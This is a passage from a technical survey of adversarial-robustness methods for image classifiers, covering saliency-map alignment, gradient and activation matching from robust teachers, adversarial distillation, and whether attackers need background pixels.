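| Ordinary | 47.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 63.2 | 34.2 |
| Random noise only | 61.2 | 2.6 | 9.5 | 0.8 | 64.6 | 36.2 |
| Best saliency map | 63.3 | 3.7 | 9.8 | 0.8 | 66.2 | 38.9 |
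| PGD-5 | 77.9 | 61.2 | 18.9 | 11.4 | 72.4 | 70.3 |

On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, nearly all of the improvement comes from the noise. The wrong map can even lower accuracy. Mangla and colleagues took some maps from an ordinary network using guided backpropagation, which keeps only the paths through the network that raise the class score. With these maps, accuracy at 1/255 was 10.9 percent, compared with 47.7 percent for a network with no defence. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, did better. On CIFAR-100, its maps from an ordinary network gave 39.2 percent at 1/255, compared with 33.2 percent for noise. At 4/255 they gave only 4.5 percent, compared with 3.2 percent for noise.

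Mangla and colleagues also tried using the saliency map for some perturbations and a multi-step attack for the rest, so training still includes an iterative attack. One version uses PGD and the other uses TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between predictions for clean and attacked images. The PGD version gained about a point over PGD training at 4/255 and took 50 to 70 percent of the time on the datasets with boxes or outlines.

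### The penalty on interpretation discrepancy

A map can also be good if it doesn't change when someone tampers with the image. Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020) train models to have such maps in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*. They use class activation maps, which show how much each region contributes to a class's score. These contributions add up to the class score, apart from a possible scaling factor, which makes a simple proof possible.

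Suppose an image of a cat gets a score of 5 for "cat" and 1 for "dog". For an attack to succeed, the dog score has to reach the cat score, so the two scores together must move by at least 4. Each score is the sum of its map, so the values in the two maps must also change by at least 4 in total. Boopathy and colleagues define the interpretation discrepancy 𝒟 as half of this total change. For any successful attack that turns class y into class y′,

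𝒟 ≥ ½ (f_y(x) − f_y′(x))

where f gives the class scores for the clean image. If no perturbation within the budget changes the maps this much, no attack can succeed. Etmann and colleagues' bound limits robustness from above, but this one guarantees it.

The guarantee only holds if training controls the worst change in the maps, and finding that change requires an attack. Boopathy and colleagues' method has two main variants. Int runs a multi-step search for the perturbation that changes the maps most. Int2 runs an ordinary PGD attack on the classification loss and penalises the change in the maps on the resulting image. Both use 40 steps on MNIST and 10 on CIFAR-10, so neither avoids the multi-step attack that accounts for most of the computation in adversarial training. The attacker's target class is unknown during training, so the penalty weights each wrong class by its predicted probability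 on the attacked image.

Under a 200-step PGD attack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Int had 27.0 percent accuracy and Int2 had 29.0, compared with 17.0 for PGD training. The test used only 200 images and a very narrow network, and 17 percent is very low for PGD training. On MNIST at the training budget of 0.3, PGD training had 89.0 percent accuracy, compared with 79.0 for Int and 84.5 for Int2. At 0.4, above the training budget, accuracy fell to zero for PGD training and 38.5 percent for Int2.

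The proof needs the maps of both classes, and the experiments support this. When Boopathy and colleagues penalised only the change in the correct class's map, accuracy on MNIST at a perturbation size of 0.3 fell from 79.0 to 12.5 percent. But these results give little evidence about whether clear maps make a model robust, because the penalty doesn't require a map to resemble anything. Since the maps add up to the scores, keeping the maps stable also keeps the scores stable, and You and Lee's loss keeps the scores stable without using maps.

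### Target gradients for every class

Ganz and colleagues give the network a target for each class gradient and reward it for pointing the right way. They minimise

L(x, y) + λ Σₜ [ 1 − cos(∇fₜ(x), gₜ(x)) ]

Here fₜ is the score of class t, and gₜ is the change that would make the image look more like class t. For the two-pixel cat classifier 4x₁ − 3x₂ − 1, the gradient of the score is (4, −3). If the image is (0.6, 0.4) and a typical cat is (0.9, 0.1), the target gₜ is the difference, (0.3, −0.3). The cosine between the gradient and the target is 0.99, so the penalty is only 0.01 times λ. Multiplying all the weights by 100 wouldn't change the penalty, because the cosine ignores the gradient's size. This makes the method a better test of whether clear maps make a model robust than one that also shrinks the gradient.

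Ganz and colleagues get their targets from four sources. The first three set gₜ = r − x, where r is an image that represents class t:

- **One image:** r is an arbitrary training image of class t, the same one for every x.
- **Class mean:** r is the average of all training images of class t.
- **Nearest neighbour:** r is the image most similar to x in a limited sample from class t.
- **Diffusion model:** an image generator supplies the direction.

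A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step. To do so, it estimates the direction in which a noisy image would become more probable, which is the gradient of log p(x). If it also receives a class label, it estimates the gradient of log p(x | t). By Bayes' rule, the difference between the two is the gradient of log p(t | x), the log probability that the image belongs to class t:

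gₜ(x) = ∇log p(x | t) − ∇log p(x)

This is the direction that makes the picture more like a truck, minus the direction that makes it more like a photograph in general. Ganz and colleagues compute it at a medium noise level. With very little noise the two terms almost cancel, and with too much the result barely depends on x.

They illustrate the effect with artificial points on a straight line in the plane. An ordinary network classified every test point correctly, but its decision boundary ran very close to the line. A small step off the line could therefore change its prediction, and PGD reduced its accuracy to zero. With nearest-neighbour targets, the boundary was much further from the points, and accuracy under PGD was 75.5 percent. This fits Srinivas and colleagues' idea that robust networks are insensitive to changes that lead away from natural images.

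The table gives the CIFAR-10 results in percent for a ResNet-18 and for a small vision transformer trained from scratch. The attack is AutoAttack. L2 means that the perturbation's Euclidean length is at most 0.5, and L∞ means that each pixel changes by at most the usual 8/255.

| Training | Clean, ResNet | L2, ResNet | L∞, ResNet | Clean, transformer | L2, transformer | L∞, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
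| Ordinary | 93.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 80.51 | 0.87 | 0.01 |
| One image | 79.46 | 46.63 | 13.50 | 78.06 | 15.47 | 0.21 |
| Class mean | 81.41 | 47.25 | 11.24 | 78.98 | 13.73 | 0.17 |
| Nearest neighbour | 80.65 | 42.12 | 7.51 | 79.00 | 13.91 | 0.15 |
| Diffusion model | 78.56 | 55.39 | 23.97 | 85.75 | 61.02 | 22.10 |
| PGD-7 with L∞ budget | 82.49 | 56.57 | 37.59 | 62.20 | 42.80 | 24.62 |
| PGD-7 with L2 budget | 86.79 | 60.82 | 19.63 | 72.81 | 42.99 | 8.13 |

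These numbers are impressive for networks trained without perturbed images. Even aligning all the gradients for a class with one arbitrary picture gave the ResNet 46.63 percent accuracy under the L2 attack. With the diffusion model, the ResNet nearly matched L∞ adversarial training under the L2 attack but was almost 14 points behind under the L∞ attack. Ganz and colleagues suspect that the gap arises because the cosine is a Euclidean measure.

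The L∞ gap is larger against good baselines. At about the same clean accuracy, the diffusion targets give half the robust accuracy that the fast one-step method N-FGSM reached in Pan and Yao's benchmark.

On the transformer, training with the diffusion targets beat adversarial training by 18 points under L2 attacks but was 2.5 points behind under L∞ attacks. Clean accuracy was higher even than with ordinary training. CIFAR-10 is a small dataset for a transformer, and Ganz and colleagues think the targets kept the network from overfitting.

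The clearest improvement over adversarial training is on STL, which has only 5,000 training images, each 96 by 96 pixels. The diffusion targets gave 74.79 percent clean accuracy and 43.53 percent under AutoAttack at 4/255, while L∞ adversarial training gave 54.90 and 28.30. Even the class means gave 33.71 percent under attack. Adversarial training is known to need a lot of data, so target gradients may be most useful on small datasets like this one. With more classes, the advantage under L∞ disappeared. On CIFAR-100 the diffusion targets gave 8.24 percent, compared with 14.63 for L∞ adversarial training. On Tiny ImageNet they gave 5.50 percent, but there was no adversarially trained network for comparison.

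Ganz and colleagues also report that their method copes better than adversarial training with attacks larger than those used in adversarial training, but this is true only for Euclidean budgets. Against perturbations with a Euclidean length of 1, the diffusion-trained ResNet kept 30.43 percent accuracy, compared with 25.26 percent for the better of the two adversarially trained networks. When attacks could change each pixel by up to 16/255, the diffusion-trained ResNet kept 1.92 percent, while the network adversarially trained on L∞ attacks kept 8.02 percent.

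The targets also help when added to adversarial training. On a wide network trained with TRADES, they raised accuracy under the L∞ attack from 43.54 to 45.78 percent and clean accuracy by 1.55 points.

The method takes a lot of computation. Each update needs at least 21 network passes, compared with 16 for PGD-7. These are one forward pass, ten backward passes for the ten class gradients and at least ten more to differentiate them. Ganz and colleagues report that an update is 2.13 times faster than with PGD-7, but they measured this with one image per batch. A graphics processor has spare capacity when a batch holds a single image and may be able to compute the ten gradients in parallel, so the speed-up may not carry over to the batches of 64 used in training. For CIFAR-100, Ganz and colleagues had to limit the sum to ten random classes per update.

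The timing also leaves out the diffusion model, which took several hours to train on CIFAR-10. The diffusion model then has to process every training image once for each class and once without a class, about 550,000 runs in total. Several classifiers can share the resulting targets.

### Edge alignment on ImageNet

For ImageNet, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found a much simpler target, the edges in the image. They had noticed that an ordinary Swin-B is most sensitive to pixels in flat regions, while robust versions are most sensitive near edges. The correlation between the log strengths of the saliency map and the edges was −0.45 for the ordinary network and +0.56 for both the network trained with a gradient penalty and the one trained with PGD-3.

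Their edge loss works as follows:

1. Filters measure how quickly brightness changes horizontally and vertically at each pixel. The sum of the two squares is the edge map.
2. The procedure draws one class at random, favouring those that the network considers likely.
3. A backward pass computes the input gradient of that class's score.
4. The loss is 1 minus the cosine between this gradient and the edge map.

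This loss does not penalize the size of the gradient. After 128 epochs, the network had 76.80 percent clean accuracy and 35.02 percent accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. PGD-3 training reached 56.16 percent under the same attack. Edge alignment therefore gave about 60 percent of the robust accuracy of PGD-3 training, which is surprisingly high for such a crude target.

It is hard to say why it works. The target is the same for every class, so a network could satisfy the loss by adding one function with an edge-shaped gradient to every class score, without becoming more robust. The network evidently did more than this. Its gradients could also have shrunk as a side effect, since the loss doesn't prevent that, and smaller gradients alone can make a Swin-B robust.

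More alignment didn't mean more robustness here either. The edge-trained network's saliency maps correlated more strongly with the edges than the PGD-trained network's did (+0.61 versus +0.56), but its robust accuracy was 21 points lower. The gradient penalty also gave much more robustness than edge training, without requiring the gradient to match any particular pattern.

### Separating cause from side effect

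Training a network's gradients to match target maps can also make the gradients smaller, and their smaller size could explain the robustness. Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019) ran the most careful test of this in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*. They trained wide networks on CIFAR-10 with a cosine loss between the correct class's gradient and a target map, plus a penalty on the gradient's size, and varied only the target maps. Some maps came from an ordinary network and some from an adversarially trained one. In one version they shuffled the pixels of each map, which destroys the picture but keeps its values. The table gives accuracy in percent.

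| Target map | Clean | PGD-40 at 4/255 | PGD-40 at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 95.00 | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| None (Jacobian penalty) | 85.41 | 32.27 | 2.51 |
| Ordinary network, plain gradient | 81.43 | 16.69 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary network, SmoothGrad | 84.39 | 28.00 | 1.84 |
| Robust network, SmoothGrad, shuffled | 85.70 | 29.19 | 1.87 |
| Robust network, plain gradient | 85.39 | 39.93 | 8.20 |
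| Robust network, SmoothGrad | 85.69 | 46.64 | 14.25 |

At 4/255, training with a meaningless target gave 29 percent accuracy, and training with the best target gave 47 percent. Most of the improvement over ordinary training therefore didn't require a meaningful map and presumably came from the size penalty, but a good map added 17 points. Maps from the ordinary network were no better than shuffled ones. Noack and colleagues tuned the strength of both loss terms on the robust network's plain gradients and reused these settings for the other targets, which puts those targets at some disadvantage.

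On MNIST, the more of the maps' pixels they shuffled, the less robust the network became, even though its gradients also got smaller. Gradient size can't explain this, so the content of the map must matter. However, the useful maps came from an adversarially trained network and may have passed on what that network had learned about which pixels are reliable. Ganz and colleagues' targets don't have this problem, since they were made without a robust network. As λ increased, their networks' gradients became better aligned and the networks became more robust.

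So training a model to have the right gradient direction can make it robust, but a clear map doesn't guarantee robustness. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also tried applying the edge loss to the saliency map, which keeps only the largest absolute value among a pixel's three colour gradients. Training made the maps follow the edges, but the network wasn't robust. It had learned a shortcut in which the gradient's sign flipped rapidly from pixel to pixel. The map doesn't show these signs because it uses absolute values, but they are the only part of the gradient that FGSM uses.

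## Can a robust teacher pass on its robustness without new attacks?

The most useful target maps in Noack and colleagues' experiments came from an adversarially trained network. This suggests saving computation by training one robust network, the teacher, with a multi-step attack and then using it to train other networks, the students, on unmodified images. The teacher still requires adversarial training, but one teacher can serve many students, and several research groups publish robust networks that anyone can download.

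The simplest transfer method keeps the teacher's weights and retrains only the last layer for the new task. This ties the student to the teacher's architecture and often gives poor accuracy. Researchers have therefore looked for properties of the teacher that a student of any architecture can copy. Copying the teacher's input gradients and internal activations works much better than copying its predictions, which is not enough to transfer robustness.

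### Copying the teacher's predictions

Knowledge distillation trains a student to give the same class probabilities as its teacher. *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?* (Shao, Yi and colleagues, 2021) tested this with robust teachers and clean images. The ImageNet teacher, an adversarially trained ResNet-50, kept 59.4 percent accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack with a small budget of about 0.8/255. Its ResNet-18 student kept 1.5 percent, no better than the 2.0 percent of an ordinary ResNet-18.

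A two-pixel example shows how this can happen. Suppose the teacher's score for "cat" is x₁ − 0.4 and the student's is the familiar 4x₁ − 3x₂ − 1. At the image (0.6, 0.4) both scores are 0.2, so both classifiers give "cat" a probability of 55 percent and the student has nothing left to correct. But changing each pixel by 0.03 can fool the student, while the teacher withstands changes of up to 0.2 per pixel. The difference shows up in the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which is (−0.45, 0) for the teacher and (−1.80, 1.35) for the student, a squared distance of 3.65. Two linear classifiers that agreed on enough images would have to be identical, but a deep network can agree with its teacher on every training image and still behave differently on images very close to them.

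### Input gradient adversarial matching

Chan, Tay and Ong (2019), in *What it Thinks is Important is Important*, trained students to copy the teacher's input gradients. Their method is called input gradient adversarial matching, or IGAM, and works like this:

1. The procedure gives the teacher a new last layer and trains only that layer on clean images from the target task, for 5 to 10 epochs. After that the teacher's weights stay fixed.
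2. For each batch of clean images, backward passes compute the input gradient of the classification loss for the teacher, Jₜ, and for the student, Jₛ.
3. A discriminator D, like the one in JARN, estimates the probability that a gradient came from the teacher. This gives the loss L_adv = log D(Jₜ) + log(1 − D(Jₛ)).
4. A second loss measures the squared distance between the two gradients for the same image, L_diff = ‖Jₛ − Jₜ‖².
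5. The student's weights move to reduce L + λ_adv L_adv + λ_diff L_diff, and the discriminator's weights move to increase L_adv.

Unlike JARN's loss, L_diff links each gradient to the specific image it was computed for. If the teacher takes images of a different size, the procedure first resizes, crops or pads the images, then backpropagates the gradient through that operation.

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent, with a budget of 8/255. For the "last layer only" rows, Chan and colleagues took robust networks trained on another dataset and retrained only the last layer for 100 epochs. These networks are closely related to the teachers but not identical to them.

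| Training | Clean | PGD-10 | PGD-20 | PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST network, last layer only | 33.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | – |
| IGAM, MNIST teacher | 93.6 | 56.9 | 43.5 | – |
| Tiny ImageNet network, last layer only | 77.2 | 28.0 | 24.9 | 22.5 |
| IGAM, Tiny ImageNet teacher, resized images | 88.7 | 47.6 | 45.1 | 43.0 |
| IGAM, Tiny ImageNet teacher, learned upscaling | 93.2 | 44.5 | 32.4 | 18.7 |
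| PGD-7 | 87.3 | 47.3 | 45.9 | 45.3 |

The student with resized images is the convincing case. It comes within 2.3 points of PGD-7 training under a 100-step attack, has slightly better clean accuracy, and is nearly twice as robust as the network with the retrained last layer. Chan and colleagues attribute the improvement to the fact that the student can learn features for the new task, while the retrained network keeps its old ones.

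The MNIST result is much harder to believe. A tiny network trained on handwritten digits, which barely works on CIFAR-10, apparently produced a student almost as robust as a network trained with PGD-7. But this student lost 13 points between 10 and 20 attack steps, and there is no figure for a longer attack. The student with learned upscaling lost 12 points over the same range and then fell to 18.7 percent at 100 steps, so the MNIST student would probably have fallen a long way too.

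On CIFAR-100, a student trained with a CIFAR-10 teacher reached 62.4 percent clean accuracy and 21.7 percent accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 60.4 and 23.5 percent for PGD-7 training. Most of the robustness came from the discriminator. The student's accuracy under attack fell to 16.0 percent without L_diff and to 3.9 percent without the discriminator. The student trained without the discriminator had almost the same clean accuracy as an ordinary network, so L_diff was probably too weak to do much by itself.

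An epoch of IGAM took 347 seconds, including a share of the time for retraining the teacher's last layer, and an epoch of PGD-7 took 815. This ratio roughly matches the number of passes each method needs per batch. The IGAM student needs 5, as with a gradient penalty, and a teacher of the same size adds 2, for a total of 7, while PGD-7 needs 16. IGAM is therefore slower than one-step adversarial training, which needs 4.

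### Does the teacher have to be robust?

Shao and colleagues dropped the discriminator, and their method, KDIGA, instead adds the Euclidean distance between the student's and teacher's input gradients to the ordinary distillation loss. They tested it on 1,000 ImageNet images with AutoAttack. With the robust ResNet-50 as teacher, a ResNet-18 student kept 31.9 percent accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.8/255, compared with 0.4 percent for an ordinary ResNet-18. At 2.6/255, still well below the usual ImageNet budget, the student kept 3.9 percent, compared with 30.0 percent for the teacher.

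They also tried teachers without adversarial training. One, an ordinary vision transformer, had 0.0 percent accuracy at 0.8/255, but its student kept 23.7 percent. So about three quarters of the robustness that gradient matching gave at this budget didn't require a robust teacher. Noack and colleagues' results with shuffled maps suggest the same. The likely reason is again that matching keeps the student's own gradients small. The teacher's robustness mattered more at 1.3/255, where the robust teacher's student kept 19.1 percent accuracy and the other student kept 7.8 percent.

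Shao and colleagues took a vision transformer that was already accurate and fine-tuned it with KDIGA and the robust ResNet-50. Clean accuracy stayed at 77.7 percent, and accuracy under attack at 0.8/255 rose from 6.0 to 32.6 percent. But at 2.6/255 it was only 1.1 percent.

### MixACM and activated channel maps

Copying gradients requires differentiating them, which Awais, Zhou and colleagues avoid in *MixACM* (2021) by copying the teacher's internal activations instead. Each layer of a convolutional network contains many channels, each of which responds to a particular pattern wherever it occurs in the image. Adversarial examples often activate channels that natural images rarely activate, and adversarial training suppresses these activations.

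MixACM takes the largest value in each channel of a layer and scales the resulting vector to length 1. The loss is the squared distance between the student's vector and the teacher's, summed over several layers. If a layer had two channels, with maxima of 3 and 4 in the teacher and 8 and 6 in the student, the scaled vectors would be (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and the layer would add 0.08 to the loss. The student also learns from the teacher's class probabilities. Both networks process mixup images, which are weighted averages of two training images, with their labels averaged in the same proportions.

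The theoretical argument has two steps. The first is a bound:

robust test error ≤ 2 · (student's adversarial loss) + (8/γ) · (worst-case gap between student and teacher) + terms that don't depend on the student

Here γ is a temperature that controls how sharp the class probabilities are, and the gap compares the student with the best possible classifier on the teacher's features. Computing the first two terms would require an attack. The second step shows that, under certain assumptions, the adversarial loss and a distillation loss based on the teacher's labels are no larger than the same losses on mixup images. Training on mixup images would then reduce both without an attack.

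The assumptions are restrictive. There are only two classes, the student already classifies every training image correctly, and the network behaves as if it had no biases. The proof also covers only attacks up to a size of roughly

ε ≤ c · R · E[1 − λ]

where c is a lower limit on the images' typical pixel size, R is the smallest absolute cosine between any training image and its input gradient, and E[1 − λ] is an average mixing weight, equal to 1/3 for the CIFAR settings. Even with c = 0.5, a budget of 8/255 requires a cosine of at least 0.19 for every training image. A single image at right angles to its gradient reduces the guaranteed budget to zero. The theorem doesn't mention channel maps either, and these account for most of the robustness in practice.

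The experiments are much stronger than the theory. The table shows CIFAR-10 results in percent for a wide network, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. AWP is a form of adversarial training that perturbs the weights as well as the inputs.

| Training | Clean | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7 | 87.1 | 47.0 | 44.0 |
| TRADES | 84.9 | 56.4 | 53.1 |
| AWP | 85.4 | 59.1 | 56.2 |
| Teacher's class probabilities only | 89.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
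| MixACM without mixup | 91.2 | 49.5 | 47.4 |
| MixACM | 90.8 | 56.7 | 53.9 |

The student reached 53.9 percent accuracy under AutoAttack, which is remarkable for a network trained without attacks, and its clean accuracy was 5 points above AWP's. The comparison with PGD-7 is a little unfair, because the teacher was a 2020 network and the student benefits from three years of progress in adversarial training. Channel maps alone, without mixup or class probabilities, gave 48.4 percent accuracy under PGD-100. The middle layers mattered most for robustness and the late ones for clean accuracy.

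On ImageNet, Awais and colleagues report 62.1 percent clean accuracy and 33.6 percent accuracy under PGD-100 at 4/255, compared with 60.2 and 31.8 percent for free adversarial training. They ran AutoAttack only on the CIFAR datasets. The ImageNet teacher and student were both ResNet-50s, so anyone who could run this experiment already had a robust ResNet-50. Transfer is then useful only if the student is better than the teacher.

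Teachers are often used to train smaller networks, and the results there are mixed. A CIFAR-10 student with 47 percent of the teacher's weights kept 43.6 percent accuracy under AutoAttack. That was a point less than PGD-7 training gave the same network, but the student's clean accuracy was 6 points higher. A very narrow student with 1 percent of the weights kept only 8.7 percent under PGD-20, where PGD-7 training gave 48.3. A shallow student with 20 percent of the weights kept only 6.5 percent, so size isn't the only issue. These networks could evidently become robust, but not by copying this teacher's channels. Awais and colleagues blame the narrow students' failure partly on the crude pooling step that shortens the teacher's list of channels.

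Awais and colleagues give no training times. They say only that MixACM needs no more backward passes than ordinary training, and that adversarial training takes about seven times as long as ordinary training. The student needs one forward and one backward pass per batch, and a teacher of the same size adds one forward pass, for a total of 3 passes against 16 for PGD-7. The teacher has to process every batch because mixup produces new images each time.

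*Transferring Adversarial Robustness Through Robust Representation Matching* (2022) describes a simpler method related to MixACM. The student matches only the teacher's second-to-last layer, on natural images. Like MixACM, the method takes about as much computation as ordinary training.

### Adversarial distillation

The term "adversarial distillation" refers to a different approach, in which the student trains on new attacks. In adversarially robust distillation (ARD), which Goldblum and colleagues published in 2020, a multi-step attack perturbs each image to fool the student. The student then learns to give the perturbed image the same probabilities that the teacher gives the clean one. With a seven-step attack, this takes at least 17 passes per batch, more than PGD-7 training, so ARD improves robustness but doesn't save computation. Shao and colleagues found ARD very slow on ImageNet,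 where it also failed to converge in their setting.

Later versions change the details but still use an attack. According to *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable* (2026), RSLAD uses the teacher's probabilities when making the adversarial examples, and AdaAD searches for the perturbation on which student and teacher disagree most. Both also need an adversarially trained teacher.

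Shao and colleagues compared both kinds of transfer on CIFAR-10, from a wide TRADES teacher to a small MobileNetV2. Accuracies are in percent. The last column gives the largest error of the linear approximation to the loss within 8/255.

| Training | Clean | PGD-20 at 4/255 | PGD-20 at 8/255 | Gradient distance from teacher | Linearity error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 84.9 | 72.3 | 56.7 | – | – |
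| Distillation on clean images | 92.6 | 12.6 | 6.0 | 1.96 | 10.3 |
| KDIGA | 93.0 | 30.2 | 17.8 | 0.59 | 4.9 |
| ARD | 91.7 | 49.5 | 20.7 | 0.57 | 3.0 |
| KDIGA and ARD combined | 90.7 | 52.6 | 27.5 | 0.38 | 2.4 |

Shao and colleagues call KDIGA's robustness comparable to ARD's, which is fair at 8/255, but at 4/255 ARD is 19 points ahead. They also mention that a different setting makes ARD more robust, but they rejected it because it lowers clean accuracy a lot.

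The last two columns suggest why attacking the student helps. KDIGA and ARD matched the teacher's gradients about equally well at the clean images. But when training included no attack, the student's loss followed that gradient less closely farther from those images, a weakness that gradient penalties share.

### Why robust teachers sometimes fail

In adversarial distillation, a more robust teacher often doesn't produce a more robust student. Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, found that students do better when more of the adversarial examples made against them also fool the teacher. This finding doesn't explain why some teachers fail to pass on their robustness. Lee and Chung (2026) offer an explanation in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*.

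Lee and Chung trained 60 networks of each architecture with six kinds of adversarial training and distillation, and looked for training images that all 60 got wrong under attack. They call these images robustly unlearnable. Of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, 5,217 were robustly unlearnable for ResNet-18, but only 1,559 for a much larger network. Which images are unlearnable depends on the network, because a large teacher may correctly classify attacked images that a small student can't.

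They use a theoretical model to show how this affects the student. Each image in the model has one patch with a robust feature, and the other patches are random noise. The student can detect the feature in most images, but in a few, only some teachers can.

1. The student soon learns the feature it can detect and fits the images that carry it.
2. The remaining errors come from the images with the undetectable feature.
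3. If the teacher is confident about those images, the loss keeps pushing the student towards the same confidence. The student can get there only by memorising the noise in each image.
4. An attacker can then add the memorised noise to a new image and overpower the feature the student had learned correctly.

With such a teacher, the student's error on attacked test images ends up at about one half or more. If the teacher's predictions on the unlearnable images are uncertain, the push in step 3 stays weak and the error tends to zero.

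Experiments with real teachers support this. Lee and Chung measured confidence by entropy, which is 0 if a network puts all its probability on one class and 2.3 if it spreads it evenly over ten. Across five distillation methods, students of a teacher with an entropy of 0.06 on unlearnable images averaged 40.7 percent accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 50.6 percent for students of a teacher with an entropy of 1.88. Between their best epoch and their last, robust accuracy fell by 7.2 points in the first group and 0.5 in the second. Across many published teachers, those with higher AutoAttack accuracy tended to have less robust students.

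Lee and Chung always attack the student during training, so they haven't shown that their explanation holds for IGAM or MixACM. But their mathematical model suggests that the problem would remain without the attack. In the model, training attacks can change only the patch with the robust feature, and the student can't detect that patch on unlearnable images anyway. Training a student to copy a confident teacher's probabilities on clean images would still push it to memorise noise.

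On clean images, though, a real student network can fit the difficult cases without memorising noise, by using weak but genuine cues that an attack would have destroyed. Relying on those cues might also make it fragile. The theory also covers only the copying of class probabilities, whereas IGAM and MixACM get most of their robustness from gradients and activations. These results therefore don't justify choosing a teacher for attack-free transfer by its entropy.

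### Attack-free transfer since 2025

Most recent work on robust teachers still uses an attack, but there is some evidence that the teacher, at least, doesn't need to be given attacked images. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) studies certified networks, which can be proven not to change their answer under any perturbation within the budget. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, students learned more from the teacher's features for clean images than from its features for adversarial ones, though the teacher did have to be robust.

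Ullah, Zaidi and Munir (2025), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through Adaptive Learning-Driven Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation*, propose a method that needs no attacks when training the student. They trained four teachers, each against a different attack, and one student on clean images with a weighted average of the teachers' probabilities. On MNIST with a budget of 0.1, the student had 93.0 percent accuracy under PGD, compared with 12.3 percent for an ordinary network.

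This contradicts the finding that class probabilities alone transfer almost no robustness, and the evidence isn't strong enough to overturn it. Ullah and colleagues tested only MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of small clothing images, and didn't use AutoAttack. They describe testing attacks on a clone of the attacked network, which would weaken the attacks if the clone had different weights. Some of the numbers are also odd. A student with a single PGD-trained teacher scored 90.9 percent under PGD but 40.9 percent under FGSM, although PGD should do at least as much damage as FGSM with the same budget. The weighting also doesn't do quite what they intend, because a teacher counts for more when its scores resemble the student's, whether or not it is right.

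## How does the teacher-guided curriculum method work?

The method of Sarkar and colleagues begins much like IGAM, by training a student on clean images to copy a robust teacher's gradients. In a second phase, the student copies only the strongest part of each of the teacher's attribution maps and learns to ignore the remaining pixels. The paper appeared online as *Get Fooled for the Right Reason* and at the NeurIPS machine learning conference as *Adversarial Robustness without Adversarial Training* (2021).

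On CIFAR-10, the student reached 59.59 percent accuracy under PGD-20, almost 14 percentage points higher than a model trained with PGD-7, and was also more accurate on clean images. Despite the NeurIPS paper's title, only the student avoids adversarial training. The teacher is trained with PGD-7, and when that training used a different dataset, the student lost nearly all of its lead.

### Two premises

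Sarkar and colleagues start from two ideas. The first is that a robust network's attribution maps follow the object in the picture more closely than an ordinary network's do. The second, which the online title refers to, is that an attacker should be able to change the network's decision only by changing pixels on the object. In a picture of a truck, for example, the attacker should have to change the truck and not the sky behind it. Sarkar and colleagues argue that this restriction weakens attacks because it leaves the attacker fewer useful pixels.

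The idea about maps has decent support. Besides the work on clear maps by Tsipras, Etmann and others, *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) found that the largest entries of a robust network's input gradient are a reasonably good guide to which pixels matter for the task, which often isn't true of ordinary networks.

A map that follows the object doesn't prove that the network ignores the background, though. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, tested this directly. They hired people to outline the objects in about 26,000 ImageNet photographs, then added random noise either to the object or to the background. Write a_obj for the accuracy with noise on the object, a_bg for the accuracy with noise on the background, and ā for the average of the two. Their measure of how much a network depends on the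 object is

(a_bg − a_obj) / (2 · min(ā, 1 − ā))

The denominator is the largest gap possible at that average accuracy, so the measure runs from −1 to 1. A network with 80 percent accuracy under background noise and 60 percent under object noise scores 0.2 / 0.6 = 0.33.

Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest scores of any group, much lower than ordinary ResNets, which means they depended relatively more on the background. They were also among the networks that lost the most accuracy when the background turned grey. But their saliency maps overlapped with the objects about as much as other networks' maps did, so the maps did not reveal the difference. These maps came from GradCAM, which highlights regions using the network's later layers, and the result may not hold for plain input gradients.

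Those ResNets had been trained against attacks with a Euclidean budget. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, explain why the type of budget matters. If a network relies only on the object, an attacker with a Euclidean budget can use the whole budget on the object. If the network also uses the background, the attacker has to divide the budget between the two, so adversarial training encourages the network to use both. With a per-pixel budget, this incentive mostly disappears, because the attacker can change the background and still change the object just as much. The incentive returns if the background cues are too strong for the allowed change to disrupt.

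Their experiments support this. They pasted new backgrounds into photographs of objects, either from the same class or from a random one, and measured how much less accurate networks were with the random backgrounds. Accuracy fell more than in the corresponding ordinary network for nine of the ten networks trained with a Euclidean budget, but for only five of the ten trained with a per-pixel budget. So a teacher with the kind of robustness that Sarkar and colleagues want may or may not rely less on backgrounds than an ordinary network.

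### How much the attacker needs the background

The idea about object pixels has some support too. *Localized Adversarial Training for Increased Accuracy and Robustness in Image Classification* (2019) describes a PGD attack that can change only the pixels outside a box around the object. On average, this reduced an ordinary classifier's confidence in the correct class from 0.71 to 0.0002. The boxes were imperfect, so a few of the changed pixels belonged to the object, but changing the background was evidently enough to fool the network.

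Unfortunately, the object is usually enough for an attacker as well. *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space* (2021) studied attacks that change only one, three or five pixels. On ImageNet, confining these attacks to the object reduced their success rate by an average of only 5.86 percent, while confining them to the background reduced it by 58.04 percent. These attacks need only a few well-chosen pixels, so losing the background weakens them less than it would weaken an attack that relies on small changes to every pixel. Still, the result suggests that keeping attackers from using the background can't produce a large gain in robustness by itself.

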